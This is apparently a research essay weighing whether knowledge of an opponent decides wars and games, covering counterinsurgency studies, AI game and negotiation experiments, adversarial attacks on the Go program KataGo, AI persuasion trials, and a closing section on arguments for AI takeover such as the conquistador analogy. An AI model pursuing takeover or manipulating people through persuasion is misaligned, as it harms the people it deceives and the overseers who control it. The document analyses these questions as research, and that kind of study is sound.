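The dataset includes only conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths in which the insurgents fought mainly as guerrillas. Lyall and Wilson classified each outcome by its political result. A government won if it destroyed the insurgent organisation or ended the war without concessions, drew if it met some of the insurgents' demands, and lost if it gave them all or nearly all of what they wanted. They therefore classified Vietnam as a loss for the United States, regardless of how many battles it won there.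 This measure is much closer to strategic success than those in most such studies, although a win did not have to last for any set time.

Lyall and Wilson's explanation is that armies stopped learning about the people around them, a problem they call "information starvation". Nineteenth-century soldiers had to buy, demand or steal their food locally, so they found out who held power in a district and who hated whom. Modern armies need fuel and spare parts from home, and the US Army in Iraq also imported its fast food. They have fewer foot soldiers and live on large, isolated bases. An army that can't tell insurgents from bystanders will punish both, and the bystanders may decide they are safer with the insurgents.

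To test this, they divided the number of soldiers in each government's army by its number of armoured vehicles in the year before the war, and sorted the armies into four groups. The most mechanised group had between 11 and 108 soldiers per vehicle, and the least mechanised had more than 834. For 167 insurgencies since 1918, they estimated how several factors changed a government's chance of winning:

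| Change | Effect on the government's chance of winning | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From the least to the most mechanised army | −50% | −89% to −7% |
| From insurgents with no outside support to insurgents with both aid and a refuge abroad | −87% | −119% to −52% |
| From a home government to a foreign occupier | −59% | −86% to −27% |

The estimate for mechanisation is compatible with a very large effect or a small one. The calculations are also rough, since a probability cannot fall by 119%. Mechanisation alone explained little of the variation in outcomes (R² = 0.02), and all the factors together explained somewhat more (0.11). After 1945, governments that used more than 25 helicopters won 4 of 32 wars, while the rest won 41 of 103. But a government may well send helicopters because a war is already going badly.

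One minor result bears more directly on knowledge than the use of tanks does. After 1945, governments did slightly worse where the local population spoke more languages. A foreign language makes people harder to understand, but places with many languages also differ from others in many respects.

Lyall and Wilson also compared what two American divisions learned in northern Iraq in 2003 and 2004. The 4th Infantry Division had one vehicle for every ten soldiers, and the 101st Air Assault Division had one for every 68. The 101st ran 200 to 250 patrols a day, mostly on foot, and brought Iraqi forces along on dozens of them. The task force that included the 4th had 35,000 soldiers but averaged only 169 patrols, most of them in vehicles. Officers who had patrolled on foot said they knew every shopkeeper and imam in their area. Lyall and Wilson rate the 101st a relative success.

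They call this comparison suggestive, which seems right, because they surveyed only 25 soldiers and marines and the two divisions had different areas to control. The 4th had Saddam Hussein's birthplace, while the 101st's area included many Kurds, who had mostly welcomed the invasion. Officers of the 101st also noticed that Iraqis told them less near the end of their tour, because the Iraqis didn't yet trust the unit that would replace them. In early 2004 a much smaller force took over Mosul, the main city in the division's area. That November insurgents overran much of the city, and most of the police fled.

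### Tanks or politics?

Armies mechanised in the same century that colonial empires lost their legitimacy, so it is hard to tell which change helped the insurgents. David Smith and Nicholas Toronto argued for the political explanation in a 2010 reply, *It's All the Rage*. *Force structure and counterinsurgency outcome* (2021) summarises the critics' argument that the principle of self-determination gave insurgents international support, made local elites less willing to collaborate and discouraged governments from using brutal methods.

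Lyall and Wilson partly anticipated this objection. When they allowed for differences between decades, more mechanised armies still did worse, so a change that affected every government equally at the same time can't explain the result. But self-determination presumably hurt a colonial power much more than a government fighting its own citizens. Lyall and Wilson tried to allow for that too by including whether the government was a foreign occupier, though this is a crude measure of nationalist feeling.

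*Force structure and counterinsurgency outcome* tests the argument on the British campaign in Cyprus from 1955 to 1959, a case that should fit it well. EOKA, an insurgent movement that wanted union with Greece, had about 300 trained fighters. By the end of 1956, Britain had almost 31,000 soldiers on the island and at most 60 light scout cars, or more than 500 soldiers per vehicle. By 1958 there was one member of the security forces for every Greek Cypriot household.

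Yet Greek Cypriots did not start volunteering information. EOKA had spies in the police and used them to choose which Greek officers to murder. The British replaced the officers they lost mostly with Turkish Cypriots, few of whom spoke Greek or knew anyone in the Greek community. Britain eventually got good intelligence, but not by winning people's trust. The article attributes the outcome mainly to politics.

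Cyprus also shows a weakness in the data. Lyall and Wilson put Britain in the second most mechanised group for this war because they counted the whole British army, including tanks that were never sent to Cyprus. Their measure may therefore be a poor guide to the soldiers whom villagers met. The campaign is good evidence that having many soldiers on foot isn't enough to produce knowledge, but weaker evidence about what knowledge would have achieved, since the British lacked it for much of the war.

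Later statistical findings are mixed. If mechanised armies know less, they should kill more civilians by mistake or out of frustration. In *Rage and the Machines?*, Mehrl (2023) found no relationship between a government's mechanisation and the number of civilians its forces deliberately killed in conflicts from 1989 to 2016. Rebels killed more civilians when they faced mechanised armies. Mehrl suggests that armoured vehicles make an army both more ignorant and more powerful, and that the two effects on its own violence may cancel out. Van Wie, who studied American and British units in Iraq with Jacob Walden, adds that how commanders use their vehicles matters as well as how many they have.

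### Chechen and Russian sweeps

The best field evidence that local knowledge helps comes from Russia's second war in Chechnya, which began in 1999. Russia recruited Chechens, many of them former rebels, to fight the insurgency. Both Russian and Chechen units carried out "sweeps", in which soldiers surrounded a village, checked papers, searched houses, and detained or killed suspected insurgents. Human Rights Watch's *Abuse and Lawlessness Continue in Chechnya* (2002) reports torture, disappearances and killings during sweeps of three villages in the summer of 2001.

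*Are Coethnics More Effective Counterinsurgents?* (Lyall 2010) compares how insurgent violence changed after sweeps by Chechen and by Russian units between 2000 and 2005. Commanders might have sent Chechen units to easier villages, which would bias a simple comparison, so Lyall used matching. He paired Chechen sweeps with Russian sweeps of villages that were similar in respects such as their record of earlier attacks. If the pairs are alike, the remaining difference in violence should come from who did the sweeping.

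Attacks fell by about 40% after Chechen sweeps relative to similar Russian ones. *Ethnic Identity and Insurgent Violence* (2010), a summary published with Lyall's comments, reports that attacks rose by 7% after Russian sweeps. So for every 100 attacks before a sweep, there would be about 107 after a Russian one and 64 after a Chechen one. Both forces fought on the same side, and the Russians had better equipment.

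Lyall's main explanation is that Chechen soldiers belonged to dense local networks, so they could find out who the insurgents were. They kidnapped and tortured relatives of suspected rebels, and the same networks also made their threats to do so more credible than those of Russian soldiers. Former rebels among the Chechen soldiers knew from experience how the insurgency worked. Lyall thinks differences in tactics are unlikely to account for the result, but he calls the evidence for his own explanation tentative.

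The effects of knowledge and threats are hard to separate here, because a soldier can threaten a rebel's mother only if he knows who she is. The knowledge may have been necessary but effective only through terror. An outsider with the same list of names, but without the reputation or willingness to carry out the threats, might have achieved much less.

An earlier study of the same war shows that force could reduce attacks with hardly any knowledge of the enemy. *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (Lyall 2009) compared villages that Russian artillery had shelled with similar villages that it hadn't. Attacks fell by 24% in the shelled villages relative to the others. We can't directly compare this 24% with the 40%, because one study compares shelling with no shelling and the other compares two kinds of sweep. But the result makes it harder to assume that a drop in attacks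 means someone understood the enemy.

Zhukov (2023) makes this point more generally in a meta-analysis of repression, finding a threshold effect. Moderate repression tends to provoke more resistance, while extreme repression can suppress it. If Chechen units frightened people enough to cross the threshold and Russian units didn't, their results would differ even if both knew the same things. But the Russian sweeps were also harsh, so local knowledge probably explains part of the difference.

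The study measures tactical success in individual villages soon after a sweep. Russia did achieve its main aim of keeping Chechnya, and Small Wars Journal's *The Other Side of the COIN* treats the war as a successful counterinsurgency. It cites 525 people killed or wounded in the whole North Caucasus in 2014 and an estimate of about 260 for 2015, a small fraction of the toll at the height of the war. Local knowledge may well have contributed to this outcome, but so did the destruction of Chechen towns and the defection of some 20,000 men to the Russian side. In 2010, shortly after suicide bombers attacked the Moscow metro, Lyall thought the stability was fragile because the militias' brutality kept producing recruits for the insurgency and the remaining rebels had moved into neighbouring republics.

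### Tips

In Iraq, researchers could study information that came from civilians. *The Empiricists' Insurgency* (Berman and Matanock, 2015) describes a model in which neighbours see rebels plant a roadside bomb. If someone reports the rebels anonymously, soldiers can use their superior weapons against them; otherwise, the rebels disappear back into the population.

According to the model, civilians report rebels when they prefer government control, so both sides have a reason to offer civilians services and avoid killing them. The model predicts that rebel violence should fall when the government provides useful services and when it becomes easier to send tips safely, and rise after government forces kill civilians.

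Eli Berman, Jacob Shapiro and Joseph Felter tested the prediction about services in their 2011 paper *Can Hearts and Minds Be Bought?* American commanders in Iraq had money for small local projects, such as repairing schools or water pipes, and spent most of it in the most violent places. Simply comparing places would therefore make the projects appear to cause violence, so the researchers followed each district over time and checked whether violence fell when spending rose. From 2007, each extra dollar per resident was associated with about 1.6 fewer attacks per 100,000 people over half a year. They found no such benefit earlier in the war.

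In 2007 the United States also sent more troops and moved many of them off large bases and into neighbourhoods. That timing fits the model, in which projects and security help each other, but makes it harder to say what the projects achieved. Another possibility is that the projects kept young men out of the insurgency by giving them jobs. Related work by the same researchers counts against that, because places with higher unemployment in Iraq, Afghanistan and the Philippines did not have more attacks on government forces.

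None of this work measured tips. Shapiro and Nils Weidmann came a little closer in 2015 by finding that insurgent violence in Iraq fell where mobile phone coverage expanded. Phones make it easier to inform on a neighbour, but they also let the Americans listen to insurgents' calls, so the information may not have come from willing civilians. Andrew Shaver and Shapiro later obtained declassified counts of tips in Iraq, and showed in a 2021 paper that people sent fewer tips after coalition forces had killed civilians and more after insurgents had. This is direct evidence for one step in the model, but the evidence for the next step, that more tips lead to less violence, is still mostly indirect.

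A tip mostly provides targeting knowledge, such as a name or the location of a bomb. Berman and Matanock think such information is far more useful to a government than to rebels, because the government has the strength to act on it. When the two sides are about equally strong, knowing where the enemy's commander is does little good if he is in a bunker nobody can reach. In an insurgency, the government has more than enough of nearly everything else, so a lack of information can be what limits it in local fights. They add that their model applies less to places that a national government has decided not to fight for, and in Afghanistan a decision of that kind ended the war.

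### Killing leaders

Decapitation means killing or capturing an adversary's leaders in order to break its organisation. It usually takes excellent targeting knowledge, so studies of decapitation can tell us what that knowledge buys. The three best-known studies are Jenna Jordan's *When Heads Roll*, from 2009, Patrick Johnston's *Does Decapitation Work?* and Bryan Price's *Targeting Top Terrorists*, both from 2012. (Bryan Price is not the Price who assessed the Human Terrain System.)

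| | Sample | Comparison | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jordan | 298 cases of a group losing a leader, 1945 to 2004 | Groups that lost leaders and groups that didn't | Groups that lost leaders were less likely to collapse |
| Johnston | 118 attempts to remove insurgent leaders, in 90 campaigns from the 1970s to 2003 | Successful attempts and failed ones | Success raised the chance that the government would win by around 30 percentage points |
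| Price | 207 terrorist groups, 1970 to 2008 | How long groups lasted with and without losing a leader | Groups that lost leaders ended sooner |

The studies disagree partly because they count different things. Suppose five groups each collapse after losing one leader, while a sixth loses fifteen leaders and carries on. Decapitation worked in five cases out of six if we count groups, but in five out of twenty if we count lost leaders. Jordan counted lost leaders, so large groups that survived many attacks weigh heavily in the results.

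Jordan and Price also measured success over different periods. Jordan counted a decapitation as successful if the group was inactive for the following two years. Price followed groups for as long as they existed, so a collapse that came much later could also count as a success. Only about 30% of the decapitated groups in Price's data ended within two years, so in both studies most groups survived the immediate loss of a leader.

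The hardest problem is that governments don't choose their targets at random. They try hardest to kill the leaders of the strongest groups, which would probably have lasted longer anyway, so decapitation could look useless or even harmful in Jordan's comparison. Johnston deals with this best because he compares only cases in which a government tried to remove the leader, and whether a bomb kills a leader or lands just after he has left the room is partly luck.

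Whether a strike hits its target is only partly luck, however. A government with better informers will hit more often, and it may also be better at everything else that wins a counterinsurgency. Johnston's estimate could therefore mix the effect of losing a leader with the effect of facing a well-informed enemy. This is a problem for anyone deciding whether to order a strike, but less of a problem for premise 3, the claim that knowing more makes victory more likely, because the governments that found their targets won more often either way. Of the studies here, Johnston's is probably the strongest support for premise 3 at the strategic level.

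Anouk Rigterink used the same idea in *The Wane of Command*, a 2021 study of American drone strikes on terrorist leaders in Pakistan, and got nearly the opposite result. Groups carried out more attacks after a strike killed their leader than after one missed, by 48% to 70% in three of the following six months. Rigterink attributes this to new leaders struggling to control their men. Both findings can be true, because a group that is falling apart may become more violent for a while. If Johnston's results apply in Pakistan, we might be wrong to call killing leaders a failure there based on attacks over the next six months.

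Jordan and Price agree more about which groups survive. Jordan found that older, larger and religious groups were especially resilient, and in later work attributed their resilience to bureaucracy and popular support. In Price's data, losing its leader in its first year made a group more than eight times as likely to end. The effect had halved by the time a group was about ten years old and had probably disappeared by twenty. Hezbollah was about forty when Nasrallah died, so by that standard it was unlikely to collapse. None of the three samples includes a state, so they are even weaker evidence about the effect of killing Khamenei.

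### What the numbers stand for

Almost all of these studies measured knowledge indirectly, through things we can count and hope will rise and fall with it. Lyall and Wilson counted vehicles, Lyall used the ethnicity of soldiers, and the research on Iraq mostly used aid spending and phone coverage. In their work on the North Caucasus, Siroky and Dzutsati used an area's forests and ethnic make-up as proxies for how hard it was to get information.

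Secrecy is one reason for this. Armies classify most of their records of tips, so for *Coethnic Bias and Wartime Informing* (2015), Lyall, Shiraito and Imai ran a survey experiment with 2,700 people in 100 Afghan villages. They asked about a programme that recruited local informants, and found that people, especially Tajiks, preferred cooperating with members of their own ethnic group. This supports the idea that a soldier's ethnicity affects what he can learn. But expressing approval of informing to an interviewer is much safer than informing, so the answers may not reflect what people would do.

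A proxy can also reflect other causes. Chechen soldiers differed from Russian ones in what they knew, whom they could frighten and how long they would stay. One way to separate these would be to find out what share of the people each unit detained were insurgents. If Chechen units identified insurgents much more accurately, that would be good evidence that they knew more. If they were no more accurate and attacks still fell further, fear would be the better explanation. It may be too late to find out, given how both sides kept records and what happened to many of the detainees.

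The outcome measures have a similar problem. Most of the studies count attacks, which can fall because the insurgents have lost, because they have moved to the next district, or because they control the village and no longer need to fight for it. Lyall and Wilson avoided this problem by coding which side achieved its political aims, but their proxy for knowledge, the number of vehicles in an entire army, is one of the least direct. The studies of Chechnya and Iraq came closer to measuring what soldiers could learn from the people around them, but they tracked its effect only over a few months in a village or district.

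## Experiments that give or withhold knowledge of an opponent

An experimenter, unlike a historian, can replay the same contest with one side knowing more. Suppose the same player meets the same opponent 2,000 times, and a coin toss before each game decides whether the player may read the opponent's plans. If the player wins 60% of the games with the plans and 50% of those without, reading the plans raised the win rate by about ten percentage points, because only chance could have made the two groups of games differ in any other way. Lyall had to look for pairs of Chechen villages that happened to be alike, and could not be sure he had found them.

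Experiments also make the circular defence harder to use. The experimenter decides beforehand what the player will know, so the record of that knowledge doesn't depend on who won.

These experiments are less realistic than actual conflicts. Most of the games have fixed rules and an agreed winner, and every player has the means to use what they know. The results are therefore better evidence about tactical success than about strategic success.

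### Reading the opponent's program

*RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, June 2026) comes about as close to this design as any experiment has. It had language models write programs that play computer games against other programs. In BattleSnake, for instance, each program steers a snake around a grid in search of food, and in RoboCode each program drives a tank and fires its gun.

Five language models each took the part of the challenger. They faced 20 target programs, five in each of four games. A challenger wrote a program to beat the target, saw the results of 30 games, revised its program and tried again, for five rounds. What it knew about the target varied:

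1. Some challengers saw only the rules of the game.
2. Some also saw a reconstruction of the target's program, which an AI system had worked out by watching the target play.
3. Some saw the target's true source code.

The paper's main text counts 540 tournaments, which at 150 games each comes to about 81,000 games. (An appendix gives 720 tournaments but the same number of games.)

The reconstructions came from the main part of the study, in which twelve models tried to copy hidden programs from their behaviour alone. The best model closed 72% of the gap between a simple starter program's behaviour and the target's, and the weakest closed 34%. Models could also write "probes", opponents designed to provoke a revealing response. GPT-5 wrote a cautious snake that would survive long enough to show how the target behaved in many situations, while a weaker model often used a probe that did nothing.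 In a comparison of four models, probing helped in 16 of 20 combinations of model and game, but the average improvement was small, and the models learned mostly from watching.

For all five challengers, the average win rate was lowest with only the rules, higher with the reconstruction and highest with the source code, so even an imperfect model of the opponent was useful.

Weak players gained the most from information about their opponent. With GPT-5 as the challenger, the three conditions gave nearly the same results overall. Having the source code gave GPT-5 a large advantage at first, but the advantage shrank towards zero over the five rounds because GPT-5 also learned from its defeats when it had only the rules. DeepSeek-v3.2 and Grok-4.1-fast barely improved without the information, so the advantage of having it lasted.

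Rahmani and colleagues support this with correlations of −0.41 to −0.81 between a challenger's win rate without information and its gain from having the source code. These are weaker evidence than they look, because luck alone would produce a negative correlation. If the source code is worthless and a model would win half its games against some target with or without it, a model that happens to win only 40% of its games without the code will look like a weak player that gained ten points, and one that happens to win 60% will look like a strong player that lost ten. A player that already wins 95% of its games also can't gain more than five points. The changes from round to round are better evidence, because they show the strong models catching up.

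The result fits the idea of a binding constraint. The strong models could learn what they needed from a few rounds of play, so having the opponent's source code soon stopped mattering. But armies rarely fight the same battle five times, so the first round is probably the better comparison for a surprise attack. In that round, the source code helped the strong models too.

The most important limitation is that the targets never adapt. They don't react to being probed, hide their strategy or change it after losing. A challenger can therefore exploit any habit it finds throughout the tournament, without the risk this carries in matching pennies. The researchers also chose the targets whose programs they had reconstructed best, which favours the reconstructions. However, the instructions probably reduced the benefit of seeing the source code, because they told challengers to write a robust program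 first and warned them against fragile exploits. I trust the ordering of the three conditions much more than the size of the differences between them.

### Using a belief and inferring one

A challenger that reads source code is given knowledge of its opponent, but in most conflicts a player has to infer what the opponent thinks from what the opponent does. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, October 2026) tested the ability to make this inference separately from the ability to use the knowledge.

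Their game was repeated hide-and-seek with two hiding places, which is equivalent to matching pennies, with the seeker winning when the choices match. The main opponents were algorithms that learn during play. The simplest counted how often the model chose each place, and the more sophisticated ones allowed for the possibility that the model might also be learning about them. Because the opponents were programs, the researchers knew exactly what each one predicted the model would do next.

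GPT-5.4 read the records of six games and chose the best action in 36 of 54 decisions (66.7%) when it relied on its own estimate of what the opponent expected. When the researchers told it what the opponent really expected, it chose the best action in 52 of 54 (96.3%). It also chose better when given the true beliefs than when given beliefs shuffled out of order, so the content of the information mattered, not just receiving it.

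The model was much worse at inferring beliefs. In a separate test on 24 games, its estimates of what the opponent expected had about twice the squared error of always answering 50%.

This game is easy once a player has the right belief. A hider who expects the seeker to look on the left will probably hide on the right, so a seeker who knows this needs only one step of reasoning. The experiment shows that GPT-5.4 can take this step, but not that it could use an accurate picture of an enemy's thinking in a war. The decisions also came from recorded games, so the opponents could not notice that the model had started to predict them.

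In another part of the study, the researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on examples of good moves. It then did better against the kind of opponent it had trained on, but its predictions of what opponents would do were still less accurate than always answering 50%. This is possible because every prediction on the correct side of 50% leads to the same move. Someone who saw only the scores might have wrongly concluded that the model had come to understand its opponents, and the circular defence rests on the same mistake.

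### Bargaining between AI agents

A negotiation has many more possible moves than the two in hide-and-seek, and a player who knows what the other side wants still has to decide what to do about it.

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues had language models bargain over the sale of a car. Each deal covered ten terms, including price, delivery date, colour and warranty, and the researchers gave each side its own random priorities. In some negotiations, one or both sides received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. The researchers ran 100 negotiations in each condition. A score of 0 means a side did no better than if it had walked away, and a score of 1 means it got its ideal deal.

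| Who saw the other side's priorities | Buyer's average score | Seller's average score | Negotiations without a deal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted helped the buyer but not the seller. The buyer's gain of 0.069 is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be luck. The seller's loss of 0.044 is less than twice its standard error, so it could be luck.

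In their written reasoning, the models identified the other side's priorities early and mostly correctly. But sellers tended to respond by offering buyers what they wanted and asking for little in return. Sellers that gave up their preferred car model or interior got almost the same price as those that didn't. The final price depended much more on the first price mentioned than on how much either side cared about price.

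The researchers then required the agents to name something to give and something to demand before every offer. This didn't make the deals more efficient, and among informed agents the share of negotiations that failed rose from 13% to 20%.

The car sellers used the information badly, perhaps because developers train language models to be helpful. They weren't caught in the trap that hurts the better-informed driver in Chicken. The experiment mainly used Qwen3-235B, with a replication on DeepSeek-R1. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may well bargain better.

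An agent can negotiate better if it works out where each offer is likely to lead. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that negotiated repeatedly with the same opponent. In one of their games, an item costs the seller 43 to produce and the buyer can spend up to 63, so they are negotiating over how to split the difference of 20. On their own, language models that could see the record of earlier negotiations mostly failed to improve over 20 rounds.

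The researchers' method adds four steps before each move:

1. A second language model reads the record and summarises how the opponent behaves.
2. The agent drafts several different moves, usually five.
3. For each draft, the second model plays the opponent, and the two models act out the rest of the negotiation.
4. The agent makes the move that led to the best simulated result.

The opponents were language models that also kept the record and could adapt to it. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3 as the agent in two positions in each of two games, for a total of 12 comparisons. The method beat the plain model in all 12 and every rival method in 11. It also did better than opponents that used three other published techniques for adapting.

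A large part of this improvement, and sometimes nearly all of it, came from considering several moves before choosing one, rather than from modelling the opponent. One of the comparison methods also drafted several moves, but had a model score them without simulating the opponent's replies. Simulating the replies produced about two and a half times as much improvement as scoring alone when Qwen3 was the buyer, but the two methods did almost equally well when it was the seller.

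The two studies used different models and games, so we can't compare them directly. Still, they suggest that AI negotiators in 2026 needed a way to use knowledge more than they needed more knowledge. Cosentino and colleagues gave their agents an accurate list of priorities, which did not help the informed side. Liu and colleagues gave theirs only a record of past behaviour and a procedure for using it, and those agents did much better.

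A negotiator can gain without the other side losing, so both studies measure something different from defeating an enemy. In Liu and colleagues' second game, the agents traded resources that they valued differently, and their combined gains were largest when both used the method.

### Poker programs that ignored their opponents

Two older results from games point in opposite directions. In January 2017, a program called Libratus played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em against four leading professionals and beat them, as Brown and Sandholm report in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*. It won an average of 14.7 big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per 100 hands, a very large margin in poker.

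Libratus aimed for an equilibrium strategy, which can't lose on average in two-player poker, rather than modeling how each professional played. It made some use of their play by recording which of their bets fell into gaps in its own strategy and filling those gaps overnight. The professionals did look for their opponent's weaknesses and compared notes in the evenings, but they still lost.

Brown and Sandholm (2019) then built Pluribus, which plays poker against five opponents at once. Pluribus learned by playing against copies of itself, starting from random play, and used no records of human games. Computing its basic strategy took eight days on one server and would have cost about $144 at cloud prices of the time. During a match it searches for better moves in the current situation, but it does not adjust to its opponents' habits.

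According to Carnegie Mellon University, where the two researchers worked, Pluribus beat 13 professionals over 10,000 hands, playing five of them at a time. Each of the 13 had won more than $1 million at poker. With six players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees that a player won't lose, so there was no proof that Pluribus's approach would work.

Brown and Sandholm give two reasons for leaving out opponent modelling. First, a program that shifts its strategy to exploit an opponent becomes exploitable itself, as in matching pennies. Second, the methods available in 2019 needed far more hands than a match contains before they could compete with human players at learning about an opponent.

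Pluribus is about the clearest case of a player winning without knowledge of its adversary. It had no information about these professionals, or about people in general beyond what the rules of poker imply. But poker suits such a player unusually well, because the rules are complete and public, both sides have the same resources, and a program can practise against itself trillions of times. A general can't rehearse a war this way without first knowing a good deal about the enemy.

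### A weak Go player that beat a superhuman one

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, plays far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat it. This adversary played many games against a frozen copy of KataGo. It could also query KataGo's neural network for the move it would make in any position, and used the results to plan its own moves.

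The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, after training with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. When KataGo examined ten million positions before every move, the adversary still won 72% of the time.

The adversary plays Go poorly enough that amateurs can beat it. It beats KataGo because, when KataGo's stones form a ring around some of the adversary's, KataGo does not detect that the adversary is about to capture the whole ring. A human beginner can learn to avoid this mistake. With no further training, the adversary used the same strategy successfully against other superhuman Go programs, and human experts learned to beat those programs with it without a computer's help.

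This result is stronger evidence than almost anything in the historical record for premise 3, that more knowledge makes victory more likely. The adversary was much weaker than its opponent by any ordinary measure. We know it won through knowledge of that opponent because it loses to players who don't share the opponent's flaw.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tried to defend KataGo in three ways.

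The first defence was to add examples of the attack to KataGo's training. The new KataGo never lost to the original adversary. But when the researchers trained the adversary further against the new version, using 8% of the computing power that the defence had used, the adversary's win rate rose to 92%.

The second defence was an arms race in which KataGo and the adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The final KataGo could beat all the earlier adversaries. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used for the final KataGo, then beat it in 81% of games with KataGo at a superhuman setting. That adversary did worse when KataGo searched more deeply.

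For the third defence, the researchers built a Go program around a different kind of neural network, in case the original kind had caused the flaw. The new program lost to the same kind of attack.

Knowledge of KataGo went out of date as soon as KataGo trained again, as we would expect if an adversary can defeat knowledge by adapting. But finding the next weakness took less effort than removing the last one, so the side that adapted last won. In these experiments that was always the attacker, which played against a copy of KataGo that had stopped learning. No experiment let KataGo keep training during the match, which would have forced the attacker to find new variations faster than KataGo could learn to answer them.

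The attacker also had a kind of access that hardly exists outside computing. It could query its opponent's response to any situation, any number of times, and the opponent kept no record of the queries. A spy in an enemy's headquarters learns the plan for one situation, and reading everything a people has written also gives far less access than the attacker had.

The poker and Go results are consistent with each other and with the theory. Knowledge of a particular opponent adds little for a player whose general strategy is already strong enough to win, but it can be decisive against an opponent that can't fix a serious flaw in time. Before 2022, few people would have guessed that KataGo had such a flaw. Its strength against ordinary opponents didn't predict how it would do against one that had studied it.

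### Taking the other side's perspective

Experiments with people are harder to run because researchers can't erase a person's memory and have them play the game again. Instead, they randomly assign people to different conditions and compare the average results.

In *Why It Pays to Get Inside the Head of Your Opponent*, Galinsky, Maddux and colleagues (2008) asked business students to negotiate the sale of a petrol station. The buyer's maximum price was below the seller's minimum, so they could not agree on price alone. But the seller would need a job after going travelling, and the buyer could offer one. A pair could reach a deal only if they discovered this.

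In one experiment, researchers told some buyers to imagine what the seller was thinking before they negotiated, told others to imagine what the seller was feeling, and gave a control group neither instruction. Buyers who imagined the seller's thoughts reached a deal in 76% of negotiations, compared with 54% for those who imagined the seller's feelings and 39% for the control group. In another experiment, with several issues to settle, negotiators who thought about the other side's perspective also did better for themselves.

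The increase from 39% to 76% is large, but the instruction gave buyers no facts about the seller. It changed what they focused on, and presumably led them to ask why the seller was selling. A deal is also a success for both sides, so the result provides little evidence about what happens when one side can win only if the other loses.

Later work makes it doubtful that imagining another person's thoughts improves understanding by itself. In 2018 the psychologists Tal Eyal, Mary Steffel and Nicholas Epley published 25 experiments in which they asked people to take someone else's perspective and then predict that person's feelings, opinions or preferences. Predictions did not generally become more accurate unless people talked to the other person. These experiments didn't repeat the petrol station experiment, and the two findings are compatible if perspective-taking helps mainly by prompting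 questions.

### Does personal information make AI more persuasive?

Persuasion is another way to get what one wants from an adversary, and researchers can easily vary what the persuader knows. The results of two large studies from 2025 seem to conflict on how much that knowledge matters.

In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people hold short online debates with either another person or GPT-4. In half the conditions, the opponent received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Before and after the debate, participants reported how much they agreed with the proposition.

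GPT-4 with personal information raised the odds that participants would move towards its side by 81% compared with human debaters without it (95% confidence interval 26% to 161%). When the two were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 with this information was more persuasive about 64% of the time. Without the information, GPT-4 was not significantly more persuasive than the humans, and human debaters did not benefit significantly from having it.

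*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger study, in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. The best instructions told the model to supply plenty of facts and evidence. Personalising the conversations moved opinions by less than one additional point on a 100-point scale.

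The studies contradict each other less than these summaries suggest. The 81% figure compares GPT-4 that had personal information with humans who didn't, so it combines the effect of the information with the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4. Isolating the effect of the information requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it. Only one of those versions beat humans by a statistically significant margin, but this doesn't establish that the two versions differ from each other.

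The first study was also too small to detect an effect the size of the second study's. If people's answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, a comparison between two groups of 200 people has a standard error of 2.5 points, and an effect of less than one point would be hard to distinguish from chance variation. Researchers can measure an effect that small with tens of thousands of people.

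An earlier experiment's results are consistent with those of the larger study. In 2024 Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts showed 8,587 people political messages written by GPT-4. Messages tailored to the reader's personal details moved opinions by 4.8 points, and the untailored comparison messages moved them by 6.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Personal information may add so little because the conversation supplies better information. Someone who says they oppose a policy because of its cost has told the model more about how to change their mind than their age and party would. Every model in the larger study could learn this during the conversation, so those that started without personal information didn't stay uninformed for long. GPT-5 in *RevengeBench* similarly soon caught up without the opponent's source code.

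These experiments gave persuaders fairly little knowledge of each person, so they don't show what someone could do with years of a person's private messages or after a relationship lasting months. They suggest that in a single conversation, a list of personal details helps a persuader much less than skill at arguing. The participants also had no strong reason to resist and often had little at stake in the issue. A commander who knows they are talking to the enemy would presumably be harder to persuade, however much the enemy knew about them.

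## Whether arguments for AI takeover depend on superior knowledge of humans

Evidence from wars and experiments suggests that knowing an opponent well decides some contests and hardly affects others. This matters for AI takeover only if an AI system would need to know humans unusually well to succeed. Lobo's argument that our own data has left us exposed depends on something like that assumption, but most of the better-known arguments about takeover don't.

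### What the proponents argue

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, probably did the most to bring the conquistadors into the debate. In 2020, his *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* responded to people who thought an AI system would have to become stronger than the rest of the world combined before it could take over. It gave three counterexamples: Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru, and Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513. All three started with tiny forces, and their weapons were better than their opponents' but far from "god-like".

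The talk recaps a post in which Kokotajlo lists having "very little data about the world" among the handicaps that conquerors overcame. Pizarro and Afonso knew more at the start than Cortés did, but they too had to learn about local rivalries and weapons as they went. He credits the victories to technology and to strategic and diplomatic cunning. The conquerors could judge which promises they could break, which outrages people would tolerate and whom they could win over.

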